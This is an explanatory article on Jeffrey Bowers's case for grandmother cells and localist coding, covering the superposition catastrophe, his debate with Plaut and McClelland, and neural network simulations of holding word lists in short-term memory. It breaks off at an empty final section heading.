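# Jeffrey Bowers on grandmother cells, localist coding and the superposition catastrophe

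## Localist and distributed codes: the dispute before 2009

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, studies how the brain stores familiar things such as words, faces and objects. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores each of them as a pattern of activity across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Bowers thinks they gave up too soon on the alternative, that a single neuron can stand for one familiar word, face or object. Neuroscientists call such a neuron a grandmother cell. They mostly mean the name as an insult because, as Bowers puts it on his research page, it seems absurd that a single neuron should code for your grandmother.

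Bowers's main statement of the case, *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), challenged a school of thought in psychology as well as views in neuroscience. That school was parallel distributed processing (PDP), an approach to neural-network modelling that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues founded in the 1980s. PDP modellers build networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, train them on a task such as reading aloud, and treat the result as a theory of how people do it. They hold that knowledge in the mind and brain is distributed. One of their main arguments against rival models with one unit per word was that no brain could work that way, an argument that fails if grandmother cells are plausible.

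### Localist for letters, distributed for words

The standard definitions come from the PDP school. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme local (most later writers say localist) if it uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities.

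A model of reading from five years earlier uses both kinds of code in one network. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, wanted to explain why people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately in a word than on its own. Their interactive activation model handles four-letter words and has three layers. The bottom layer has units that detect strokes at each position, the middle layer has one unit for each letter at each position, and the top layer has one unit for each word.

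When the input is TIME, the strokes in the first position excite the unit for an initial *t* and inhibit the units for initial letters that lack those strokes. The active letter units then excite the units for words that have those letters in the same positions and inhibit the other word units. The word units also inhibit one another, since only one word can be in that spot. As the unit for *time* becomes the most active, it sends activation back to the units for its four letters, and this feedback makes letters in words easier to see.

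Plaut and McClelland pointed out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, their 2010 reply to Bowers, that whether this network is localist depends on what one is asking about. The word layer is localist for words, and the letter layer is localist for letters. But the letter layer is distributed relative to words, because each word activates several letter units and each unit serves several words. TIME, for example, activates four letter units, and TAKE, TREE and TOWN also activate the unit for an initial *t*.

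Localist units can respond to items other than their own. In the same model, BLUR activates the unit for *blur* strongly and the unit for *blue* a little. Localist theorists also usually allow several redundant copies of each unit. Mike Page, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, allows for both in his definition from 2000, which he restated almost unchanged in *Localist models are compatible with information measures* (Page, 2017). He defines a model as localist for words if, for every familiar word, it has at least one unit that responds maximally to that word.

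People in this debate mix up selectivity and sparseness. Selectivity measures how few different things a single unit responds to, while sparseness measures how small a share of all the units responds to a given thing. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, stress that a code can have either one without the other.

If a network of 1,000 units codes 5,000 words, and each word switches on 10 units, then any one word activates only 1% of the network, so the code is sparse. But there are 50,000 pairings of words with units, so the average unit responds to 50 words. This is a sparse distributed code, and its units are unselective. If the same network codes only two words, with 500 identical units for each, then each word switches on half the network. That code is not sparse, yet every unit responds to exactly one word. A finding that few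 neurons fire to a given picture therefore gives Bowers's position little support on its own, because he needs neurons that each respond to few things.

### Where the grandmother came from

*Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to a serious proposal that predates the joke about grandmother cells. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted single neurons for faces, hands, places and emotional expressions, and called them gnostic neurons. He had two main reasons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons in the cat's visual system respond to increasingly specific shapes further along the pathway, and Konorski supposed that this progression continues. He also knew of patients who had lost the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after damage to one area of the brain.

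Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, had not heard of Konorski's idea when he told his students a story around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The story has thousands of mother cells, so an objection that works only against a single irreplaceable neuron does not apply to the original idea.

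In 1969 Gross, David Bender and Carlos Rocha-Miranda made the first recording that seemed to fit the idea. They found a neuron in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region near the top of the visual pathway, that responded selectively to images of hands. Gross had reviewed Konorski's book the year before and thought that knowing it had probably primed the group for what they saw. Bowers and colleagues report that he was nervous about calling the neuron a "hand cell" and suspected that other researchers ignored the work for a decade because they did not believe it. From the early 1980s several laboratories replicated and extended the findings on hand and face cells.

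A hand cell falls short of being a grandmother cell because it responds to hands in general. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers treats this as a difference in how broad a category the neuron picks out, with a particular person counting as a narrow category. The psychologist Max Coltheart objected in a comment under the post that a grandmother is a single thing, not a category, so a cell for even a narrow category does not qualify. Gross judged that most face cells also fail to meet a strict standard for grandmother cells, because even the most selective ones usually fire, though more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

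Recordings from people brought the idea back. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. In 2005 the group reported a neuron in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. Another neuron fired to Halle Berry, even masked as Catwoman, and to her written name, so no visual feature of a face can explain its response. *Discover* (2009) reports that, overall, 132 of 993 neurons responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to only one person or thing.

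The patients saw only about 100 pictures, a tiny sample of what they knew. In a test the next day, the Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Quian Quiroga doubted that he had found grandmother cells in the strict sense, and estimated that each neuron responds to a few dozen things.

### Why modellers preferred distributed codes

PDP modellers had reasons to prefer distributed codes that did not depend on neural recordings, the best known being generalization. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, most people who learn that chimpanzees like onions would think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose a network represents chimpanzees as 1110 and gorillas as 1101, where each digit is a unit that is on or off. It learns the new fact by giving each active unit a connection of strength 1/3 to an output that means "likes onions". Chimpanzees now drive that output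 to 1. Gorillas share two of the three active units, so they drive it to 2/3 with no further learning. If the network instead used one unit per animal, only the chimpanzee unit would gain a connection, and gorillas would not activate the output.

A localist modeller has to add a mechanism for generalization, usually by letting activation spread between units for similar things. Hinton and colleagues admit that localist and distributed systems are then hard to tell apart. The interactive activation model already generalizes in its own way. MAVE is not a word, but it partly activates the units for *have*, *gave* and *save*, and feedback from these units makes its letters easier to see, consistent with McClelland and Rumelhart's findings on human letter perception. So having one unit per word does not prevent generalization, as long as there is overlap elsewhere in the network, in this case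 among the letters.

Localist and distributed networks also respond differently to damage. If a distributed network loses one unit, many patterns get slightly worse but usually none disappears, which modellers call graceful degradation. If the interactive activation model loses its unit for *time*, Plaut and McClelland note, it can no longer recognise TIME as a word. Localists answer that a network can keep spare copies of each unit, which solves the problem but requires more units.

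A localist code with *n* on-off units can represent *n* things, while a distributed code has up to 2ⁿ patterns available. With 20 units, that is 20 things against 1,048,576 patterns. Lecture slides on neural networks from the University of Toronto describe one neuron per entity as inefficient for this reason, and an efficient code as one in which each neuron is active half the time.

Larry Abbott, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee thought they had found this exponential growth in the brain. In 1996 they analysed recordings from 14 face-responsive neurons in macaques and estimated that *N* such neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50% accuracy. Page objected that localist neurons would give the same result. In his example, a cell for his great-aunt would respond quite strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell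 therefore carries information about faces it does not stand for, and recording from more such cells yields more information. Page simulated a localist face-recognition network and reproduced the pattern that Abbott's group had taken as proof of distributed coding.

His objection rules out those recordings as evidence, but a localist network still cannot code more familiar items than it has units. This limit is less worrying because Bowers claims dedicated neurons only for familiar things, so a person needs cells for the faces he or she can recognise and not for the billions of others on earth. A brain with billions of neurons has enough neurons for that, even if each cell has spare copies.

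### The superposition catastrophe

All of this concerns a network that represents one thing at a time. Hinton and colleagues conceded that it is hard to represent two things at once, such as chimpanzees and onions, if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Christoph von der Malsburg named this difficulty the superposition catastrophe in 1986. The two patterns merge into a blend, and the catastrophe is that the blend could have come from more than one set of items.

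Four units are enough to show the superposition catastrophe. Let the distributed code be A = 1100, B = 0011, C = 1010 and D = 0101, so that each item turns on two units and each unit is on for two items. Let the localist code be A = 1000, B = 0100, C = 0010 and D = 0001. When two items are blended, a unit is on if either item turns it on.

| Items active together | Blend in the distributed code | Blend in the localist code |
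|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1111 | 1100 |
| C and D | 1111 | 0011 |
| A and C | 1110 | 1010 |
| A and D | 1101 | 1001 |
| B and C | 1011 | 0110 |
| B and D | 0111 | 0101 |

The blend of A and B is 1111, and so is the blend of C and D. No later stage of the network that receives 1111 can determine which pair produced it. In the localist column, each pair has a different blend, which shows directly which items are present.

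The example shows that some distributed codes fail, but not that all do, and even here four of the six pairs can be identified from their blends. Other codes do better. Suppose the items are 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, so that each unit is active for three of the four, and the units add up their inputs instead of just switching on. The first two items then give 2211, the last two give 1122, and every possible set of these four items has a different sum. If the units can only be on or off, though, every pair gives 1111, so the blend cannot show which two items are present. The outcome therefore depends on which patterns the network uses and how its units combine them. Bowers's group suitably limits the claim in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), describing the blend of nonselective codes as "often" ambiguous.

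Networks can also avoid the problem while keeping distributed codes. Hinton and colleagues proposed separate modules for separate roles, so that the "agent" units represent chimpanzees and the "patient" units represent onions. This works for representing who likes what. It helps less with a list of words, where the items are all of one kind and have no such roles, unless the network has a module for every place in the list. Von der Malsburg himself suggested using timing, so that the units for one item fire together and at different times from the units for the other.

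Page and Bowers used the superposition catastrophe to argue for localist models in psychology. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, Page (2000) counted a model as localist if it had localist representations, however many distributed ones it also had. In *Challenging the widespread assumption that connectionism and distributed representations go hand-in-hand*, Bowers (2002) argued against the idea that anyone who models the mind with neural networks (connectionism) is committed to distributed codes. The interactive activation model, which two founders of PDP built, is a counterexample to that idea.

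Plaut and McClelland (2000) objected to Page's method from the PDP side in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*. They argued that a modeller should train a network on a task and see what it learns, rather than decide in advance what each unit stands for. They also thought that much of what Page liked about localist models, including their ability to generalize, came from the distributed patterns he fed into them, and that he had not explained where those patterns come from.

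Plaut and McClelland expected dense, overlapping codes where similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English aloud. Where similar inputs can need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces, they expected much sparser codes with less overlap, though they added that, as far as they knew, this tendency was not well documented. They conceded that localist representations are most useful for tasks of this second kind. They still distinguished sparse codes from localist ones, partly because sparse distributed codes handle large numbers of items far better. But if the task determines the code, a task that requires a network to hold several words at once might also produce localist units. Training a network on such a task would test this.

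## The 2009 article and the exchange with Plaut and McClelland

In the 2009 article, Bowers mainly aimed to show that findings in neuroscience are compatible with localist models in psychology. Compatibility was enough to answer the PDP argument that no brain could work as localist models propose. But he also made the stronger claim that localist models explain recordings from single neurons better than PDP models do. The 2010 replies weakened this claim much more than the claim of compatibility.

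### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Bowers thought that the usual evidence against grandmother cells, that neurons fire to more than one thing, did not address the critical question. In a passage that Plaut and McClelland quote, he wrote that this question is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to more than one. He gave the example of the unit for *blue* in the interactive activation model, which also responds a little to BLUR but codes for one word. A neuron that fires strongly to one face and weakly to a few others could likewise code for only the first face.

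He then argued that the recordings fit this view. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, list the main findings: neurons in Quian Quiroga's patients that fired to one person, object or scene, and neurons in monkey visual cortex that responded selectively to body parts, objects or faces. They acknowledge that most researchers take such findings as support for sparse distributed codes.

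Bowers's last step was to argue that the distributed codes he ascribed to PDP fit the recordings badly. He split distributed codes into three kinds:

- **Dense:** many units are active for each thing, and each unit responds to unrelated things.
- **Coarse:** many units are active for each thing, and each unit responds to similar things.
- **Sparse:** few units are active for each thing, and each unit responds to unrelated things.

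Bowers takes PDP theorists to expect sparse codes only in the hippocampus, and coarse codes, if anywhere, in the motor system and the dorsal pathway, the visual route that guides movement. The ventral pathway, which people use to recognise words, faces and objects, would then have to use dense codes. A neuron in a dense code should respond to many unrelated things, so nobody could work out what it stands for by recording from it. This makes it hard for the theory to explain a neuron that fires to one face out of many.

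In 2010, *Psychological Review* published two comments on the article, one by Plaut and McClelland and one by Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman. It also published Bowers's reply to both, *More on grandmother cells and the biological implausibility of PDP models of cognition*.

### Which units fire, and where the knowledge is

Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers never defined "codes for". Their best guess was that the phrase referred to where a network stores its knowledge. In a PDP network, a pattern of activity is the network's interpretation of the current input, while the knowledge that produces the pattern is in the connection weights. Knowledge about one word may be stored in the connections of a single unit or spread across those of many.

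Plaut and McClelland thought Bowers had confused representation with knowledge when he discussed the interactive activation model. He denied that the model's letter layer has distributed representations of words, because if it did, the letter pattern for a word should do much the same job as the word unit, and it does not. They saw no reason why patterns at different levels should do the same job. The retina contains all the information about an object in view, but it cannot support recognition until later visual areas re-represent that information. In their view, Bowers's claim makes sense only if it is about knowledge, since the model's knowledge that TIME is a word lies entirely in the connections of one word unit.

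The distinction matters because electrodes measure activity, so a neuron that responds selectively to a face does not show that knowledge of the face lies in that neuron's connections. But Plaut and McClelland also say that localist knowledge can cause distributed activity, so a researcher who sees many neurons fire to a face cannot conclude that the knowledge is distributed either. This helps Bowers if he claims only that the recordings are compatible with localist models, but it undermines any claim that they favour those models.

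Bowers came closer to a definition in a later blog post. He described a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds most strongly to one familiar category and less to similar ones, with the person identifying the category when the neuron fires beyond some threshold. This is easy to check in a model, because the modeller sets the threshold, but a researcher studying a brain would have to find out where the threshold is.

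### Does PDP require dense codes?

Bowers had written that a core claim of the PDP approach would be false if PDP models learned sparse, coarse or local codes. Plaut and McClelland replied that PDP makes no such claim. They repeated their 2000 argument against Page that the task and the learning procedure determine the code. They noted that four of the six authors Bowers cited as treating dense coding as a core claim, including Bowers himself, advocated localist models. The other two, Jeffrey Elman and Paul Smolensky, had said only that it does not matter to the approach whether single units can be interpreted.

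Plaut and McClelland proposed replacing Bowers's three kinds of code with two scales, sparseness and "perplexity", which is the degree to which the things that activate a neuron are unrelated. A code can be sparse and still have high perplexity. For example, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus may fire in completely different places in two very similar environments.

This answers the charge of falsification, because selective neurons are no evidence against PDP if it is compatible with every combination of sparseness and perplexity. But unselective neurons are then no evidence for PDP over its rivals. Plaut and McClelland also granted that standard PDP networks leave out a lot of physiology. The networks have no separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, for example, and they learn by sending error signals backwards through forward connections. Plaut and McClelland replied that the models simplify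 in order to explain behaviour. Localist modellers can say the same, which makes it harder to dismiss localist models on biological grounds.

Plaut and McClelland most wanted a model to represent similar things with similar patterns of activity, as the brain does. They cited a 2007 study by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues, who showed monkeys many pictures of natural and man-made objects and found that the patterns in inferotemporal cortex formed clusters much like those in trained networks. This gives distributed codes less support than it seems to, because localist units that respond a little to similar things would also produce clusters. Plaut and McClelland left open whether the individual neurons in that study had interpretable responses.

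In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), Bowers used Plaut and McClelland's principle of discovering representations against them. He argued that if the codes networks learn reveal what is useful for a task, then networks that learn localist codes show that such codes have computational advantages.

### One cell in 850

Plaut and McClelland cited a 1992 study by Malcolm Young and Shigeru Yamane as typical of the evidence on faces. Of 850 neurons in the monkey temporal lobe, one responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, and weakly to one other. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that the neuron may have responded to a feature that was distinctive among those 27 faces but is common elsewhere. Ruling this out would require varying the face systematically to see when the neuron stopped firing.

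Plaut and McClelland also asked what the other 849 neurons were for. A localist would naturally answer that they code for faces the monkey did not see in the experiment. But the selective neuron might also have fired to some of those faces, and nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything.

The neuron's rarity is compatible with Bowers's position. If neurons were divided evenly among about 23,000 things, and each responded to only one, 27 faces would activate about one neuron in 850. But a single neuron is far too little data to support such an estimate, and Young and Yamane described their results as sparse population coding.

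Plaut and McClelland set aside neurons of the Jennifer Aniston type because they are in the hippocampus and nearby memory areas, while Bowers's hypothesis is about visual recognition. This is a serious difficulty for the hypothesis, since the most selective neurons are outside the visual areas it mainly concerns. Neurons in the superior temporal sulcus, part of the monkey temporal lobe, respond to about a third of the stimuli on average. In a comment under his blog post, Bowers suggested that single neurons in visual cortex may also respond selectively to specific things when these are familiar, and cited 1995 recordings from monkeys by Nikos Logothetis, Jon Pauls and Tomaso Poggio.

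### How many things does one human neuron respond to?

The best-known estimate comes from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006). The medial temporal lobe contains the hippocampus and its neighbours. The quantity estimated is *a*, the fraction of the things a person knows that activate a given neuron. A strict grandmother cell has *a* = 1/*U*, where *U* is the number of things the person knows, while a neuron in a fully distributed code has *a* = 1/2. Waydo and colleagues started by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on the responses of 1,425 neurons recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients.

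The estimate of *a* depends on what counts as a response. When they required firing at least five standard deviations above baseline, the most likely value was 0.23% and the mean was 0.54%. When they lowered the threshold to three standard deviations, these values rose to 0.70% and 1.2%. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

The same fraction gives both how many neurons respond to an average thing and how many things activate an average neuron. The table uses Waydo and colleagues' assumptions that the medial temporal lobes have about a billion neurons and that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things.

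| Value of *a* | Neurons that respond to each thing | Things that activate each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 million | 20 to 60 |
| 0.54% | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100 to 300 |

Plaut and McClelland cite estimates that about 2 million neurons represent each thing and that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 things. The first estimate assumes a sparseness of 0.2% and the second 0.54%. This mismatch does not affect their conclusion, because even 20 things per neuron is far more than one. They add that the hippocampus probably has sparser codes than other regions, so most neurons elsewhere are likely to help represent hundreds of things.

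Bowers had suggested in 2009 that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland rejected this in a footnote, correctly noting that the estimate concerns distinct things. A neuron that responds to only one of *U* things therefore has *a* = 1/*U*. If *a* is at least 0.002, *U* is at most 500, but people recognise far more than 500 things.

Waydo and colleagues themselves raised one way around the limit of 500. The neurons might belong to a memory system that tracks a few hundred recent or familiar things, and each neuron might then respond to only one or a few of them. But such neurons might signal that something is recent or familiar, not what it is, in which case they would not be grandmother cells either.

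The recordings also contain too many responsive neurons for a strict grandmother code. An average session had 42 neurons and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 pairings. If each neuron responded to exactly one of 10,000 things, researchers would expect about one response in every three sessions. They found an average of eight responsive neurons per session. Simon Thorpe, who is sympathetic to grandmother cells, acknowledges in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that the hit rate "seems too high".

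Part of the excess may come from how researchers find neurons and choose pictures. An electrode in the hippocampus may have more than 100 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five, because most of the others are silent. The pictures also showed celebrities, landmarks and relatives the patients knew well. For these reasons Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The true code could be considerably sparser, but for the strict version to be correct, these biases would have to account for a roughly twentyfold difference.

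### Testing a localist model in the same way

Bowers defends a less strict version, in which a grandmother cell can respond weakly to similar things. So he, Gubian, Davis and Adelman asked how many things a unit responds to in a model that everyone agrees is localist. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes the result, which they published the same year. They recorded from the Spatial Coding Model, a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. With settings that let the model identify words correctly, each unit responded to roughly 50 words. The unit for DOG responded most to DOG, but also to LOG, FOG and JOG.

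Fifty words out of 30,000 is about 0.17%, close to the bottom of the range for human neurons. So finding that a neuron responds to 50 things does not show that it belongs to a distributed code. Page reached a similar conclusion when he reproduced other supposed signs of distributed coding with a localist model.

These results support Bowers's claim of compatibility, but they do not show that the human neurons are localist, because a sparse distributed code can produce the same number. Knowing which things activate a neuron would be more informative. The other words that activate the DOG unit look like DOG and activate it less. In a sparse distributed code of the kind Bowers described, a neuron might respond just as strongly to several unrelated things. The Aniston neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow fits neither description neatly, since the two actresses are related by a television series more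 than by their looks.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and neural recordings together, but doubted that researchers should try to sort neurons into types. They argued that localist, distributed and grandmother cell codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, and suggested measuring sparseness instead. They also thought that coding may differ across the brain, with distributed codes in the first sensory areas and sparser codes in higher ones.

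This is sensible advice for describing a recording, but a single number leaves out what Bowers and his critics disagree about. For example, two neurons can each respond to 50 things, but one may respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to 49 related things, while the other responds to 50 unrelated things. Localists can also deny that their central claim is a matter of degree, since under Page's definition a model is either localist for words or not.

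### Toast and tulips

Plaut and McClelland thought their most difficult challenge was the question of what counts as "one thing". A grandmother is an easy case because she is a specific person whom her grandchild meets repeatedly. They asked about a piece of toast they imagined Bowers eating for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He encountered it only once, so he must have recognised it as toast from his experience with other pieces.

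A localist can respond by proposing a unit for toast in general, just as the unit for *time* covers every printed instance of the word. But toast varies in its bread, its brownness and whether it has butter, jam or Marmite on it. Plaut and McClelland argued that wherever the localist stops adding units, a single unit will cover differences that matter in some situation. If the localist instead gives every piece of toast its own unit, recognising a new piece depends on many units together, so the code is no longer localist. In a distributed code, two pieces of toast can have overlapping patterns that differ slightly, and experience can increase the difference when it matters.

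Bowers replied in 2010 that his theory requires a unit only for each class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. Plaut and McClelland had also mentioned a tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers argued that McClelland needs a unit for that tulip only if he can identify it among other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the vivid detail of each flower may come from the neurons active at all levels of the visual system.

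In his reply, Bowers describes the tulip example as an argument that the brain has too few neurons, and he answers that argument. But Plaut and McClelland were mainly concerned with how to draw the boundaries between things. Bowers's test is whether a person can identify something. This settles many cases, but it is less clear for toast with Marmite, because a person can distinguish it from other toast when the difference matters and ignore the difference when it doesn't. Bowers also leaves much of the detail of perception to patterns over many neurons. His theory is therefore narrower, with localist units identifying familiar things at the top of a system that is distributed lower down.

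Whether a tulip unit should be called a "grandmother cell" matters less. Coltheart does not call units for categories grandmother cells, but still counts them as local representations in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

The restriction to familiar things became central again in 2017, when Le Chang and Doris Tsao published *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They recorded from face-selective neurons in monkeys and found that each tracked position along a single dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space". A pattern over about 200 neurons was enough to code a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces, and Quian Quiroga wrote in the same issue that the finding might end the dispute over grandmother cells in visual cortex.

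Bowers objected that the monkeys were looking at human faces they did not know. He had written in 2009 that nobody claimed there were individual neurons for novel faces, so failing to find them in monkeys does not refute grandmother cells. He also disputed that Chang and Tsao had overturned a long-standing assumption, since almost nobody was arguing for grandmother cells except "a few oddballs", including Thorpe, Page and himself. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extended the objection about unfamiliar faces to the main evidence against grandmother cells. They want neuroscientists to compare the units in localist models with neurons responding to things the animal or person can identify.

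The objection is fair, but it does not provide the missing evidence. Chang and Tsao described a code that works for faces the animal has never seen, and such a code could in principle represent familiar faces too. Bowers needs recordings from visual cortex that show neurons responding more to one familiar individual than to anyone else, across different views.

Even that would not show that the neurons help anyone recognise a face. Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert made the related point against Chang and Tsao in 2017 that a researcher may work out which face an animal saw from neurons that the animal does not use for recognising faces. Bowers agreed with them, but the same caution applies to a neuron that fires only to Jennifer Aniston. To show that such neurons matter, researchers would have to change the neurons' activity and see whether recognition changes. That is difficult if millions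 of neurons respond to each thing, but much easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can record from every unit and remove any of them.

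## 2014 to 2016: networks trained to hold several words at once

Bowers's group both recorded from units and removed them in networks that hold lists of words in short-term memory. They built on Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's 2006 PDP model of immediate serial recall, the task of repeating a list in order right after hearing or seeing it. The model seemed to be evidence against the group's view. It holds every item of a list over the same units at once, which should make it vulnerable to the superposition catastrophe, yet it recalls lists about as well as people do.

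### How a distributed network recalls a list

Botvinick and Plaut's model has one input unit and one output unit for each letter. The network has 200 hidden units between them, whose roles it learns during training. The hidden units send activation to one another, so the activity from one letter persists while the next letter arrives. Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009) explain in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models* that the network learns a different pattern for each letter in each position. It stores ABC by activating the patterns for A in position 1, B in position 2 and C in position 3 together.

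Botvinick and Plaut accepted that such blends can be ambiguous. They argued that the network handles this ambiguity by learning which sequences were common in training and favouring the most likely one. People show a similar bias, recalling strings of letters better when neighbouring letters often occur together.

Bowers, Damian and Davis thought the model relied too heavily on a bias towards familiar sequences. Such a bias should make new sequences hard to recall, but people can easily repeat a new one such as "blip-blap". Bowers and his colleagues trained a version of the model in which each letter was a pattern over several input units. It recalled more than half of its lists of six familiar letters, but almost no list that contained a letter left out of its training.

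Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that learned 999 of 1,000 possible syllables and could then recall the missing one. Bowers's group got a similar result after training on 500 of 600 syllables. In *Postscript*, their last reply, Botvinick and Plaut concluded that the criticisms did little to challenge their model. But neither side had shown whether the networks that recalled new syllables were still using distributed codes.

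### One word against several

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis examined the hidden units of networks they had trained to hold several words at once and recall them in any order. They allowed any order so that any effect would come from holding the words rather than from tracking their positions.

Martin (2021), who tried to reproduce the results in a Bristol doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, gives the fullest description of the design. Each word had three letters, and the network had 200 hidden units and one output unit per word. Each network trained on lists of a single length (one, three, five or seven words). After the last word, it had to switch on the output units for all the words in the list at once.

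Bowers's group then presented words one at a time and gave each hidden unit a selectivity score for each word or letter:

*selectivity score = lowest activation for items with the property − highest activation for items without it*

If the word "cot" activates a unit to 0.8 and no other word activates it above 0.25, the unit scores 0.55 for "cot". For a letter, the calculation uses the unit's weakest response to any word containing that letter, so one weak response can greatly lower the score. Some units respond less to every word with a letter than to any word without it. The group gave these units a negative score, equal in size to the gap between the two sets of responses. They called a unit localist if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

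Networks learned distributed codes when they held one word at a time, but many localist units when they held several. In a later talk, Bowers showed one hidden unit that responded selectively to "cot". In networks with a 30-word vocabulary, the number of localist units rose as the lists got longer. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a dedicated unit.

With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and no unit became selective for a word. Units became selective for letters instead. Martin gives these figures for the 300-word networks:

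| Words held at once | Accuracy after training | Average number of localist letter units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The letter units are better evidence for Bowers's view than the word units. A hidden unit for "cot" matches an output unit that the modellers had already assigned to that word. But in the 300-word networks, each letter was a pattern over three input units and each output unit stood for a whole word, so no unit outside the hidden layer stood for a letter.

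The group's University of Bristol press release, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces* (2014), described only the word units. Its example was separate units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which can all be active at once without ambiguity. The 300-word networks did not learn word units, though they might have with more hidden units. Their letter units only partly solved the problem, since the networks still failed on four out of five lists of seven words.

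### Can localist units help with new words?

In a follow-up published online in 2015 and in print in 2016, Bowers and colleagues asked how networks recall words they have never seen. PDP theorists usually credit distributed codes with this ability. In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly had argued that the cortex needs distributed codes to generalize, while the hippocampus needs selective ones to learn quickly without overwriting old memories. But people can hold several new words at once, so their code has to handle both unfamiliar words and the blending of several words' patterns.

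The new network had 30 input units, ten each for a word's first consonant, vowel and last consonant. This gave 1,000 possible words, each of which switched on three units. The network also had 200 hidden units, and 30 output units that matched the inputs. It had to recall lists of up to nine words in order. Bowers and colleagues trained one version on 30 words and another on 300, until each could recall about half of its lists of six familiar words. Only the version trained on 300 words could recall lists of new words, and it recalled them almost as well as lists of familiar ones.

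To test whether 30 words were too few to learn from, Bowers and colleagues trained the same network on one word at a time. By the time it recalled all 30 familiar words, it also recalled 59% of new ones, rising to 81% with more training. With a vocabulary of 300 words, it recalled 98% of new ones at the same stage and 100% with more training. So the small vocabulary was part of the problem, but having to hold whole lists made it much worse.

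Bowers and colleagues ran each of the four conditions five more times, and localist hidden units appeared only in the networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary. Those networks averaged 12.4 units with scores above 0.5. One such unit was almost fully active for every word containing *k*, including words the network had never seen, and almost inactive for all other words.

Bowers and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the blends. There are about 594,000 ways to choose six words from 30, but about 963 billion from 300. With 30 words, a network can keep distributed codes and resolve most blends by favouring familiar words, though it will then tend to turn new words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit each blend, so the network learns units for single letters, which also work for new words made of the same letters. The explanation is plausible,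 and counting how often the small-vocabulary network replaced new words with familiar ones would test it directly.

They also reran the older networks and found the same association between localist units and recall of new items:

| Network | Recalls new items? | Units scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Botvinick and Plaut's original model (2006) | No | 0 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis's letter network (2009) | No | 0 |
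| Botvinick and Plaut's syllable network (2009) | Yes | 18 of 75 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis's syllable network (2009) | Yes | 12 of 200 |

The networks that succeeded had also trained on far more items, and a large vocabulary may produce both localist units and success, so the comparison does not show that the units caused the success.

The top row conflicts with Bowers's statement in the 2017 talk that the 2006 model and related ones had solved the superposition catastrophe "by learning localist representations". According to a footnote in the follow-up, no unit in the 2006 model was above 0.5. That model held several familiar letters at once with distributed codes, as Botvinick and Plaut had said.

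### Why did 30 words give different results?

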